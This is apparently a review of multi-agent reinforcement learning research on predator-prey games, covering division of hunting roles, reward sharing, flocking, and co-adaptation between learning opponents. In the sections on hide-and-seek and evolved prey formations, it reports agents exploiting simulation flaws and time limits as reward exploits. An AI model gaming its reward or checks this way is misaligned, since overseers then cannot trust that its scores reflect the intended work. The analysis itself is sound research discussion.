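The studies also disagree partly because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues' main result concerns kills. They show one scene in which a predator may be blocking, but they did not measure how often predators took different roles. Tsutsui and colleagues measured both captures and roles, and found that predators in teams of three divided the work more clearly when they shared the reward, but caught no more prey. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) similarly reports that agents built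 on language models earned a high reward in a cooking game without coordinating, because each could reach everything it needed. A high score and a clear division of roles are therefore poor evidence of each other.

The number of touches needed to catch the prey may also affect how the predators hunt. In Zhao and colleagues' game, a kill takes five touches on average, which favours several predators crowding the prey, and rewarding the killer draws them all towards it. In Tsutsui and colleagues' game, a predator lying in wait needs to touch the prey only once. Neither study varied this rule, so its effect is a guess.

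A real but narrow conflict remains. Tsutsui and colleagues' pairs caught more prey when they shared the reward, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that selfish predators did best in every condition they report. Zhao and colleagues' results pool several conditions, so the comparison between group sizes, for example, averages over different movement penalties. The sharers' poor results could come largely from the versions of the game that penalise movement. Resolving the conflict would require testing pairs under both algorithms with full reward and no movement penalty.

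### Roles without sharing, and sharing without roles

Selfish predators can divide the work as well. Tsutsui and colleagues saw teams of three with individual rewards sometimes block the prey's escape by using the edge of the square and one another's movements. Competition may be the reason. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) considers learners that each specialise in one kind of situation and split the reward with any rival that has made the same choice. If a situation is worth V₁, two specialists in it get V₁/2 each. One of them gains by moving to an empty niche worth V₂ whenever

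V₂ > V₁/2

Similarly, in a hunt for one prey, a selfish predator that follows behind a partner will seldom reach the prey first, so it may do better on the other side of the prey, where the prey is likely to run. It would then act as a blocker even though it gets no reward for its partner's captures.

Other recent work suggests that sharing rewards does not reliably create or destroy roles. *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) trained teams of five StarCraft units with the same algorithm, giving each unit either a reward proportional to the damage it did or an equal share of the team's reward. Teams with individual rewards won 48 per cent of battles, compared with 39 per cent for teams with shared rewards. When the units could not observe their own type, the figures were 39 and 24 per cent. Only the second gap is convincing, because each condition had only three runs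 and the results in the first comparison varied widely. Units with individual rewards also differed more from one another in the actions they chose.

The study then tested whether a simple classifier could identify a unit's type from the activity inside its network. Under both reward schemes, accuracy was about 74 per cent when units observed their own type and 49 per cent when they did not, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The network's separation of unit types therefore came from what the units observed, not from the reward scheme. However, these types are closer to assigned roles than to enacted ones, because the game gives each type its own abilities.

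All five units used one network, whereas each of Tsutsui and colleagues' predators had its own. This difference may matter more than the reward. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* also covers a game in which agents must clean a river so that apples will grow. When each of the seven agents had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a language model, three gathered 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and gathered none, and one hardly moved. When all seven used the same adapter, they behaved almost identically. Separate weights alone did not guarantee a division of labour, which also disappeared when the agents had to write out map coordinates instead of choosing from a menu.

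### Wolves that are paid for company

A designer can also reward predators for being near a capture. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, did this in Wolfpack, a grid game where two wolves chase one prey. A wolf captures the prey by touching it. If the other wolf is within a set distance, the capture radius, both receive a team reward. Otherwise the captor receives a separate reward for a lone capture, and its partner gets nothing.

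In a 2017 DeepMind study, Leibo and colleagues varied the team reward and the capture radius, and counted how many wolves were nearby at each capture. Each wolf learned independently with its own deep Q-network. Raising either the reward or the radius increased the benefit of hunting together, and led to more joint captures and fewer lone ones.

Zhao and colleagues also rewarded predators according to their distance from the kill, but a nearby partner took a share of a fixed total. *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise divides the reward for each capture among the predators on the prey's square. In both games, the predator that makes the kill receives less when another is close enough to share the reward. In Wolfpack, when the team reward exceeds the reward for a lone capture, a selfish wolf gains by waiting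 for its partner, and a wolf that stays far away earns nothing. This discourages idling at a distance but still rewards a wolf for being nearby even if it contributes nothing. Counting the wolves near the prey also does not show whether they played different roles.

Leibo and colleagues use Wolfpack to study social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off. They compare four payoffs. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets S and the other gets T. The game is a social dilemma when

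R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S

and when either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

These conditions make the difference between splitting and full payment easy to see. Take two predators with the same chances as before, 30 per cent for one hunter and 50 per cent for two, and let hunting cost 1.7 points:

| Reward | Both hunt (R) | Neither hunts (P) | Hunts alone (S) | Idles while the other hunts (T) |
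|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Paid in full to each | 3.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

When predators split the reward, each does better by staying idle regardless of what its partner does, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Giving each predator the full reward removes the dilemma because hunting then becomes the better choice in either case. The dilemma would return, however, if the penalty for hunting were high enough.

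Players in a Markov game act over many steps instead of choosing once between hunting and idling, so Leibo and colleagues took trained policies that behaved cooperatively or uncooperatively, played them against each other and recorded the payoffs. They found a Prisoner's Dilemma in both Wolfpack and their other game, Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. Larger neural networks made players more cooperative in Wolfpack but less cooperative in Gathering. DeepMind's explanation is that cooperation is the harder behaviour to learn in Wolfpack because it requires close coordination between the wolves. Two games with the same kind of payoff table can therefore produce different behaviour, depending on which strategy is harder to carry out.

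### Whether the blocker has a model of its partner

Tsutsui and colleagues concluded from their trained predators that animals may not need advanced cognition to hunt in complementary roles. An earlier version of the paper said the predators hunted this way without modelling one another's abilities. The journal's reviewers objected that a network with no explicit model of its teammates may still have an implicit one in its weights. One reviewer added that the values learned in Q-learning already reflect what the other agents can do.

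Tsutsui and colleagues agreed that this was hard to check and narrowed their claim. In the published paper, they say that the predators have no explicit mechanism comparable to "aspects of theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think or want. That claim is secure because it describes how the predators were built. But they also state that the predators did not infer others' mental states. The reviewers' objection still applies to this stronger claim, since a network might learn to do something nobody built into it.

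The internal activity of the predators' networks partly supports the reviewers. In the pairs with shared rewards, this activity was organised by how far each predator was from the prey. The distance between the partner and the prey was not among the network's inputs, so the network seems to have derived some information about its partner's situation. This is far from predicting what the partner will do. The evidence is also only correlational, and after the review Tsutsui and colleagues stopped saying that these distances "mediated" the hunting.

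Each predator in their hand-written pair checks which of the two is closer to the prey and, in some cases, whether a distance is below a threshold, then follows a fixed rule such as chasing or lying in wait. The pair divides the roles much as the learned predators do, although neither member predicts anything about the other. Complementary hunting in this world therefore does not require a model of one's partner. The learned predators may still have one, because two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

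One reviewer suggested a linear probe, a simple model trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. If the probe predicted the partner's next move better than a similar model given only the predator's inputs, the network would have computed something about its partner's behaviour. An experimenter would then have to alter that information, as Grupen did with concept estimates, and see whether the blocker moved differently. The result might also differ in a harder environment. Tsutsui and colleagues' predators could always see one another, and the reviewers pointed out that hunting with hidden or unfamiliar partners might require predators to track more about each other.

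## Flocking and other group behaviour from survival rewards

The prey in most of these games share no reward. Each one loses points only when a predator touches it. Yet prey trained this way often come to move as a group. As with the chaser and the blocker, the question is whether they are working together or only appear to be.

Some researchers get flocks by rewarding something close to flocking. In *Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (2025), agents that learned to avoid both crowding and drifting apart also came to move in the same direction. Li, Li and Zhao (2023) used a reward with no term for neighbours in *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*. When a predator touched a prey, the prey lost 1 point and the predator gained 1, but the prey stayed in the simulation.

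Three predators and ten prey trained for 2,000 episodes of 100 steps in a square world that wrapped around at the edges. Both sides had the same top speed. Each agent could see the positions and headings of up to six predators and six prey. The prey shared one network and the predators another. The algorithm was a version of MADDPG in which each critic receives only its own agent's observations.

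### How much the prey grouped

Li and colleagues measured spacing and alignment. Spacing is the average distance from a prey to its nearest neighbour, divided by the greatest distance possible in the arena. Alignment compares the headings of the same two prey:

alignment = ½ · |h + h′| = cos(φ/2)

Here h and h′ are arrows of length 1 pointing the way each prey faces, and φ (phi) is the angle between them. The result is 1 if the prey face the same way, 0.71 if they face at right angles, and 0 if they face opposite ways. It averages 0.64 for random headings.

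Over training, spacing fell slightly, from 22 to 19 per cent, while alignment rose much more, from 0.65 to about 0.82. Both measures started at chance level, since ten prey scattered at random would also have a spacing of about 22 per cent. Both averages include the start of each episode, before any group has formed. Later in an episode, trained prey reached a spacing of about 15 per cent and an alignment of 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees between neighbours.

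Grouping was weaker when agents could not see far. With a visual range of one third of the arena's size, spacing was about 20.5 per cent and alignment was 0.75.

The predators also learned to break up groups, often driving towards the centre of a flock, scattering it and then chasing an isolated prey. They frequently caught prey at the edge of a group. Sometimes a predator slowed down and gave up when the prey it was chasing joined a flock, which Li and colleagues interpret as confusion. The predator may instead have been saving energy, because movement had a small penalty. Li and colleagues illustrate these behaviours with snapshots but do not count them.

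### Taking the predators away

Prey that flee the same predator will face the same way even if they ignore one another. To rule this out, Li and colleagues removed the predators after training. The prey still moved in close alignment, so they were not merely running from a common threat.

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a later paper from the same research group, reports that without predators, the prey kept facing the same way but did not draw any closer together. Gathering therefore still depended on the presence of predators.

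Li and colleagues also trained prey with no predators from the start, and neither spacing nor alignment changed. This is a weak control because the only reward left was the penalty for moving. The best policy was therefore to stay still, and prey that never move or turn keep their random headings. *Evolution of Collective Behaviour in an Artificial World* provides a better control because its prey had reasons to move. They learned to stay inside their living area and avoid collisions. In 20 evolutionary runs without predators, they spread out and formed practically no groups.

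### The line between two predators

To find out what the prey were steering towards, Mi and colleagues mapped the trained policy's response across the whole arena:

1. Take one moment of the simulation and place a virtual prey at some point. The real agents cannot see it, so it does not affect them.
2. Work out what a prey at that point would observe, and feed this into the trained network.
3. Record which way and how sharply the network would turn.
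4. Repeat for every point, and colour the map by the answer.

The colours changed abruptly along lines where the real prey gathered. These lines were the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram, which here divides the space into one cell per predator. Each cell contains every location closer to its predator than to any other, so the two nearest predators are equally far from any point on a boundary.

If two predators stand 10 metres apart on an open plain, the boundary between them is the straight line that crosses the midpoint of the gap at right angles. A prey in the gap, 3 metres from one predator, flees towards this boundary, whichever side it starts on. When it gets there, it is 5 metres from both predators, and a step to either side would bring it closer to one of them. It can only get safer by running along the boundary, away from the gap. Prey from both sides therefore end up on the same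 line, and those that run the same way along it look like a flock.

In mathematical terms, the safety of a location x is its distance to the nearest predator:

d(x) = min(|x − p₁|, |x − p₂|, …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the predators' positions. If d were height on a map, the Voronoi boundaries would be the ridges, and a prey that always turned away from the nearest predator would climb to a ridge. It would not need to know that other prey existed.

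The measurements support this account. The network's turning response changed about eight times as steeply near the boundaries as elsewhere. When the predators stood still, the prey settled about 0.05 units from the boundary, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written flocking models. When the predators moved, the prey followed the shifting boundary, though less closely if the predators were twice as fast. But the flocking models are a poor comparison, because they consist of rules about neighbours. Prey with a hand-written rule to turn away from the nearest predator would be a better comparison. If those prey also settled about 0.05 units from the boundary, fleeing alone would explain the result.

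Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey with parts of their observations missing, using 20 random seeds. Without their neighbours' headings, the prey still aligned and grouped, so they were not copying the direction of those around them. Without relative positions, the grouping disappeared. The prey therefore need positions, but the paper does not separate the positions of predators from those of other prey, so it does not show which ones matter. Prey that cannot locate a predator cannot flee from it, so they would lose the boundary whether or not they had been attending to one another. Hiding only the other prey would help distinguish these two explanations.

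### What else was built in

The title of Li and colleagues' paper says that survival pressure is "sufficient" for swarming, but their agents had more than that to learn from. Every agent also received

−0.01·|forward push| − 0.1·|turning rate|

at each step, to represent the energy used in moving. Li and colleagues call this term "decorative". With their limits on movement, though, turning at full rate for a whole episode loses 5 points, as much as five steps of contact with a predator. Pushing forward at full power loses only 1. The penalty therefore favours long straight runs, and prey that seldom turn will keep any alignment they have reached. Training without predators shows that the penalty does not produce flocks by itself. Whether survival pressure produces them by itself would require training with predators and no penalty, and the paper reports no such test.

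The shared network is another possible source of alignment. In *Aquarium* (2024), six prey learned to escape one predator that followed hand-written rules. When the prey shared a network, they all swam in the same direction throughout a recorded episode. They survived better than prey with separate networks, but not as well as prey with a hand-written rule to turn away from the predator, so training had settled on swimming in formation even though a better strategy existed. Li and colleagues' prey could observe their own heading, so a shared network could have given them all the same preferred compass direction, which would keep them aligned after the predators had gone. A shared preferred direction cannot be the whole explanation, because these prey formed several flocks with different headings when predators were present. Training each prey with its own network would help show how much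 the shared network contributes to alignment.

The wraparound world also affects how prey group. Prey that run far enough from a predator approach it again from the other side, so even one predator creates a boundary. In *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019), the prey lined up along this boundary. When the researchers pinned the predator in place, the prey gathered as far from it as they could and circled there.

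Li and colleagues also replaced the wraparound edges with solid walls and, to speed up learning, used hand-written predators that ran straight at the nearest prey. The prey flocked much as before but collected along the walls. When they also lost 0.1 points for touching a wall, they swirled round the arena instead.

Mi and colleagues tested whether the swirl was a response to predators. They altered the prey's observations so that the nearest predator always appeared at the prey's own position, which gave no clue about which way to flee. The prey kept swirling and did not hit the walls. The critic's estimates were also lower near the walls, as expected if the prey had learned that walls lose points. The wall penalty, which is unrelated to being caught, therefore largely explains the swirl's shape.

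Earlier evolutionary work also casts doubt on the word "sufficient". *A Balanced Mixture of Antagonistic Pressures Promotes the Evolution of Parallel Movement* (Demšar, Štrumbelj and Lebar Bajec, 2016) suggests that prey may need both pressures that push them together and pressures that drive them apart to evolve parallel movement. Li and colleagues' predators may have supplied both, since they learned to pick off stragglers and to break up flocks.

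### Whether flocking is cooperation

Biologists distinguish two ways a group can protect its members: it can shift attacks onto others, or it can make the predator hunt less efficiently (*Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats*). Shifting attacks is competition, even if the prey stay close together. A less efficient predator benefits all the prey, but they are not necessarily cooperating, because each may join the group only for its own safety.

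Hahn, Phan and colleagues, in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms* (2020), measured both effects. Their ten prey gained 1 point for every step they survived and lost 1,000 when caught. The predator followed a fixed rule and chose its target at random from the prey within range, so a nearby companion could draw it away. The researchers trained one prey at a time and copied its policy to the rest, which learned to flock. They then replaced some of the flocking prey with "turn-away" prey, which flee from the predator and ignore everyone else. The table gives the average number of steps that each kind survived:

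| Group of ten | Flocking prey | Turn-away prey |
|---|---|---|
| All flock | 517 | none |
| One turns away | 561 | 415 |
| Four turn away | 612 | 576 |
| Five turn away | 619 | 620 |
| Six turn away | 614 | 642 |
| Seven turn away | 610 | 619 |
| All turn away | none | 183 |

A prey that leaves a flock of ten shortens its life from 517 steps to 415, while the nine that stay live longer. No prey gains by leaving alone, so flocking is a Nash equilibrium, at least when turning away is the only alternative. Flocking also makes the predator less efficient, as the survival times imply about 1.9 catches per 100 steps when all ten prey flock, compared with 5.5 when all ten turn away.

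But a flock of ten is not the best arrangement. If six turn away and four flock, every prey survives for more than 600 steps. The group cannot reach this arrangement one prey at a time, because a prey only benefits from leaving once four others have left. Giving every prey the same policy also rules out a mixture. Hahn and colleagues conclude that a swarm can sustain itself by making those outside it worse off, even when all its members would do better in another arrangement.

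The flock did even worse in larger arenas. When the sides were twice as long, ten turn-away prey clearly outlived ten flocking prey. In their 2019 paper, Hahn and colleagues had found the same in larger groups and compared flocking to defection in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which would make spreading out the cooperative choice.

These results depend on a predator that is easy to distract. Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues trained a predator instead in *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting*, and prey that turned away from it were harder for it to hunt than prey that flocked.

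Selfish behaviour can lead to a fair division of danger. In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter, Heuthe and colleagues (2023) tested the biologist W. D. Hamilton's proposal that animals herd because each tries to put others between itself and danger. Hamilton measured a prey's risk by the area closer to it than to any other prey. This area is a Voronoi cell around the prey, whereas Mi and colleagues drew cells around the predators. Monter and colleagues rewarded each of 100 agents for making its own cell small and penalised it for getting too close to a neighbour. The agents formed a rotating group in which every member kept moving between the centre and the edge. Over about 500 steps, their average risk became almost identical.

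Li and colleagues' flocks also seem to come from selfish choices that coincide. Each prey loses points only when it is caught, and each update to the prey's shared network is based only on how an action affects the prey that takes it. The line between two predators explains how such prey could gather without attending to one another. Li and colleagues suggest that predators largely create the flocks by squeezing the prey into the remaining space. None of these studies reports a prey accepting more danger to itself to make others safer, which would be evidence of cooperation.

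### Social and solitary prey in one population

If a mixture of flocking and solitary prey does better than a flock, it might appear when prey do not all share one policy. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, gave every agent its own network, and let the rewards themselves evolve. A prey's reward at each step was

r = w(eat)·food + 0.01·w(act)·effort + 0.1·w(prey)·nearness of prey + 0.1·w(pred)·nearness of predator

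where each w is a weight that the prey inherits from its parent with small random changes. A negative w(pred) works like fear, and a positive w(prey) makes company rewarding. Newborn prey inherit the weights but no skills, so each has to learn how to behave from scratch. Prey that find food and avoid predators live longer and have more offspring, so their weights spread.

In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. Members of one mostly had positive weights for seeing both prey and predators, and they lived in larger groups. Members of the other had negative weights for both, were more often alone, and turned away more sharply when they met a predator. The two lineages lived side by side for millions of steps before the solitary one became more numerous. Prey with positive and negative weights for predators coexisted in all five runs with the standard settings, though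 the dominant kind varied.

In these populations, prey with separate networks also formed groups, which partly answers the objection to Li and colleagues' shared network. But survival was no longer the social prey's only reward, because they had also evolved a reward for being near others.

The conditions also affected how social the prey became. Prey evolved more fear and a stronger preference for company when predators had wider mouths, which could catch them from more angles. More prey evolved to avoid one another when food was scarce, presumably because neighbours compete for food. When fixed pitfalls replaced predators, the agents evolved to avoid company in every run.

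### Different ways of attacking

The best formation also depends on how the predator picks its target. *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina, 2026) evolved groups of 100 prey against one faster predator with a fixed attack rule. The prey's movement combined three flocking tendencies (matching neighbours' headings, staying close and avoiding crowding) with three escape tendencies (dodging sideways, fleeing directly and wiggling). Evolution adjusted the strength of each tendency, selecting for the number of prey alive at the end. Unlike in the other studies, it could therefore favour behaviour that helped the group at an individual's expense.

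| The predator attacks | Prey surviving | What the prey evolved to do |
|---|---|---|
| The centre of the group | Nearly all | Avoid the predator individually, in a looser formation |
| The nearest prey | Up to about 60 of 100 | Mostly hold formation and ignore the predator |
| A random prey | Between these two | Mostly hold formation, with some avoidance |
| The most outlying prey | 52 to 91 of 100 | Mostly hold formation, with wiggling |

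Attacking the centre fails because there is usually no prey exactly there, so the prey have little need to flock. According to the paper's abstract, evolution favoured a weak tendency to flee directly under all four rules, but the detailed results show a fairly strong tendency under this one.

When the predator attacked the nearest prey, the best groups in three of the five trials kept their starting grid and moved straight ahead while the predator ate them one by one. The predator could eat several prey at once if they bunched together, so even spacing limited the losses until time ran out. If the purpose was to learn how to escape, this strategy is a reward exploit that depends on the time limit and on a starting layout that was the same in every simulation. These prey would score almost perfectly on Li and colleagues' alignment measure, although they were only continuing in their starting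 direction.

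## Learning against opponents that also learn

The predator in van Haren and colleagues' simulation followed a fixed rule, so a formation that saved prey early in evolution still saved them at the end. This is no longer true when the predator learns too. Each side's learning then changes the problem that the other side has to solve, a process known as co-adaptation. In a game like simple tag, it might go like this:

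1. Untrained prey wander about, so a predator scores by heading straight for them.
2. Once predators chase, prey do better by fleeing. They are faster, so a straight chase stops working.
3. Predators now do better by heading for the point where the prey will be.
4. This works only if the prey keep to their course, so prey learn to turn late. A predator then does better with a partner on the far side.

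The rules and rewards stay the same throughout, but the predator's best response does not. The best response is the policy that earns most against the prey as they currently behave:

best response to π(prey) = the policy π that maximises J(π, π(prey))

Whenever training changes π(prey), a different predator policy may become the best one.

The outcome can depend on which tactic the agents learn first. Suppose three pursuers can either attack a target directly or surround it. Against an unskilled target, direct attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time and surrounding it without practice succeeds 30 per cent of the time, so the pursuers practise direct attacks. The target then improves until direct attacks succeed only 50 per cent of the time. Surrounding it would now succeed 70 per cent of the time after long practice, but only 20 per cent of the time at first. The pursuers therefore fall into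 a learning trap and keep attacking directly. If they had faced the skilled target from the start, their direct attacks would also have been unpractised and might have succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. They would then have started by practising surrounding, the better tactic.

When predators and prey adapt to each other, both sides can develop more elaborate tactics (escalation), or tactics that had disappeared can return (cycling). Separate training runs can also settle into different but equally stable arrangements (multiplicity).

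### Escalation in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example of escalation. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. On each step, the hiders gain 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite score. For the first 40 per cent of an episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents earn no points for handling objects.

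Six stages followed:

| Starts after about | New tactic |
|---|---|
| 0 episodes | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
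| Later still | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last and did not foresee "box surfing", in which an agent grabs the box it is standing on and moves the box along with it. This works because an agent can push itself along even when it is not touching the ground. Box surfing is a reward exploit if the purpose was to learn physically sensible behaviour, but an unforeseen solution if any win within the rules is acceptable. Baker and colleagues list it among the ways their agents exploited small inaccuracies in the simulation.

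The order of the stages makes sense because seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a shelter to climb into. Which stages appear also depends on the training conditions. When the researchers varied the layout less between episodes, fewer stages appeared, and some hiders ran away holding boxes as shields. Training on much smaller batches of experience never converged.

A new counter-tactic does not always restore the balance. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. The six stages also don't show that the last hiders would beat every earlier kind of seeker, since each tactic only had to beat the one in use at the time.

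### How old tactics return

This gap matters because a counter-tactic can also return both sides to the strategies they started with. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) described this in a simulation of small wheeled robots. The robots evolved over generations rather than learning from rewards during their lives. In each generation, the best 20 of 100 predators and the best 20 of 100 prey supplied slightly altered copies of their networks for the next.

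The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast but could sense things only 3 or 4 centimetres away. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within the time limit, and otherwise the prey scored 1. Each side had two main tactics, and neither side had one that worked against everything:

- Predators that chase catch prey that stay still near a wall.
- Prey that keep moving fast outrun predators that chase.
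- Predators that wait and strike when the prey comes close catch prey that keep moving.
- Prey that stay still are safe from predators that wait.

When the prey go back to staying still, chasing becomes the best response again and the cycle restarts. In the best of ten runs, fast-moving prey appeared in generation 21, disappeared in generation 36, and returned in generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators appeared in generation 10, gave way to chasers in generation 38, and returned in generation 57.

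The robots faced only the best opponents of the previous ten generations. Fast-moving prey were absent for about 22 generations between their first two appearances, so for part of that time selection did nothing to preserve the predators' ability to catch them.

Training scores cannot reveal a cycle, because they stay level both when predators and prey improve at the same rate and when neither improves. Nolfi and Floreano therefore tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. Averaged over ten runs, later robots did no better than earlier ones.

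When the prey also had a camera, with a 240-degree view, both sides kept improving for much longer instead of cycling. Nolfi and Floreano attribute the earlier cycling to the prey being nearly blind, so that they could refine a tactic only so far before having to switch to another. The sensors an agent is given as part of its assigned role can therefore affect whether its enacted role lasts.

Researchers also tried drawing opponents from all earlier generations, a method called the Hall of Fame. Tactics became more stable, and robots from later generations did better. But once the prey had cameras, robots evolved in the ordinary way tended to beat those evolved with the Hall of Fame, although results varied a lot between runs.

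Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain this by distinguishing three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible ones. In their view, the Hall of Fame guarantees only historical progress, because robots can become too closely adapted to the opponents in the archive. Their method evolves ten robots against ten opponents, then tests the robots against all 80 opponents in the population and discards those that have improved against the ten but got worse against the rest. Predators and prey evolved this way made global progress over many generations.

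The archive did better in a later comparison. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) tested four methods on a predator-prey problem, and all four, including a plain archive, made global progress in the long term. Simione and Nolfi's method did best. The comparison used a newer evolutionary algorithm, in which each change partly follows the direction of past changes. This may have helped the robots keep tactics that worked against earlier opponents, so the archive may not be the only reason for the progress.

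### When one side learns faster

Escalation and cycling both require each side to be able to respond to the other. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) describes a simulation in which the prey never became significantly better than chance at evading predators. To reproduce, a prey had to be near a predator when the predator died, which meant risking capture. The paper reserves "co-evolution" for an arms race in which each side overtakes the other in turn. When one side changes its behaviour in response to the other without gaining an advantage, the paper calls this reactive behaviour.

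A similar imbalance appeared in a game of tag between simulated humanoid robots. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained one network to play both pursuer and evader, with the role as part of its input. The pursuer wins by coming within half a metre, and the evader wins by avoiding this until time runs out. Pursuing was much easier to learn. Within several hundred rounds the pursuer won consistently, and training broke down. An evader that always loses gets little indication of which dodges were better.

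Hogg and colleagues restored the balance by changing how often the network trained in each role. Whenever evaders won less than half the time, the researchers raised the share of training spent evading by five percentage points, and they lowered it again once evaders won at least half. They did not change the game or its main rewards, so training time alone can determine whether a role develops at all.

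The network's Elo rating, a measure of strength calculated from wins and losses, rose steeply for about 5,000 rounds and then stayed near 1,200 until training ended after about 40,000 rounds. At that rating, it would be expected to beat an untrained network, rated zero, in about 999 games out of 1,000. Behaviour kept changing after the rating levelled off. A version from round 19,000 was better at catching earlier evaders, and versions from rounds 39,000 to 43,000 were better at escaping earlier pursuers. Hogg and colleagues conclude that the advantage alternated between the two roles. They trained only once, so another run might have produced a different sequence.

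### Two predators and two exits

Separate runs can end differently even when the prey does not learn at all. Return to the prey in a dead end with two exits. Suppose each predator earns 10 points if they guard different exits, and nothing if both guard the same one, because the prey leaves by the other:

| | Partner guards left | Partner guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Predator guards left | 0 | 10 |
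| Predator guards right | 10 | 0 |

If the partner goes left with probability q, going left earns a predator 10(1 − q) points on average and going right earns 10q. At the start of training q is about 0.5, so neither exit is better. If chance raises q to 0.55, going right earns 5.5 points and going left 4.5, so the predator starts to favour the right. Its partner then gains more by going left, which raises q further. Eventually one predator always goes left and the other always goes right. Either assignment is a Nash equilibrium. Choosing each exit with equal probability is also an equilibrium, but it earns only 5 points on average, and any small imbalance moves the pair away from it.

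Suppose two pairs of predators train separately. In the first pair, predator 1 guards the left exit and predator 2 the right. In the second, predator 1 guards the right and predator 2 the left. Each pair earns 10 points on every hunt. If predator 1 from the first pair then hunts with predator 2 from the second, both go left, get in each other's way and let the prey escape, even though each learned a strategy that works with its original partner. If a hunt depends on three such conventions, each with two equally likely outcomes, two predators from separate runs will agree on all three only one time in eight.

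*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this kind of loss by pairing players from separate training runs. On one small map of a laser tag game, players earned 34 per cent less with a player from another run than with their training partner, and on another map 72 per cent less. In two other games the loss disappeared, presumably because those games did not require coordination. Laser tag is not a joint hunt, so the percentages do not carry over to predators, but the contrast between the games fits the two-exit example.

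*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* provides more direct evidence from a two-chaser version of tag. Chasers trained with a standard method did well with their training partner against the runner they had practised on. They did much worse with an unfamiliar partner or against an unfamiliar runner. The paper attributes this to free riding and to conventions that suited only the original partner.

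Multiplicity may also explain why MADDPG's results varied so much between Zhang and Mazumdar's training runs in simple tag. The prey was frozen, but the two predators were still adapting to each other. Some runs may have settled on worse arrangements than others, or may have progressed less in training. The spread in reward cannot distinguish these explanations. It also may not reveal multiplicity at all, because the left-right and right-left arrangements earn exactly the same reward. Telling those arrangements apart would require position maps or swapping predators between runs.

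### Drones that rarely encircle

The order of discoveries may help explain a result with simulated drones. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained three drones carrying nets to catch a fourth that was just as agile. Each side played half its episodes against the other side's latest policy and half against older policies from a growing pool, with the hardest opponents chosen most often.

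The evader soon learned to fly close to the walls, which the pursuers tended to avoid because they lost points for leaving the arena. Gavin and Bronz responded by penalising the evader for leaving a smaller space in the middle. The pursuers then learned to exploit that penalty by splitting up, pushing the evader towards the edge of its space and cutting it off when it turned back.

In many hunts, one pursuer made a fast first attempt while the other two approached more slowly, ready for a second. The pursuers seldom surrounded the evader, though they did so when they happened to be in the right positions. Gavin and Bronz suggest two reasons. Early in training, the evader was easy to catch by direct attack, so the pursuers learned that first and were slow to replace it. The evader was also confined to a small space, so it had few escape routes and encirclement was less necessary.

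If the pursuers attacked directly because they were stuck with an early habit, encirclement would have caught more evaders. If they did so because the small space made encirclement unnecessary, direct attack was at least as good a strategy. The second explanation is plausible because the evader's space was only about 5 per cent of the arena's volume.

The rewards also favoured taking turns to attack. A collision between pursuers ended the episode and brought a penalty as large as the reward for a catch, so closing in together was risky. Pursuers also received a small penalty for every metre between them and the evader, which discouraged waiting at a distance.

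Gavin and Bronz propose testing a larger arena. Training new pursuers against a skilled, frozen evader from the start would also be a useful test. If they learned to encircle it in the same small space, the order of discoveries would be a better explanation than the size of the arena.

### What can be forecast

Gavin and Bronz also played every team of pursuers against every evader, for 10,000 episodes each. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the pursuers caught the evader within ten seconds without a crash:

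| Pursuers trained against | Hand-written evader | Evader trained on hand-written pursuers | Evader trained on a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand-written evader | 65.2 | 43.9 | 3.5 |
| Only the latest learned evader | 69.3 | 62.5 | 22.5 |
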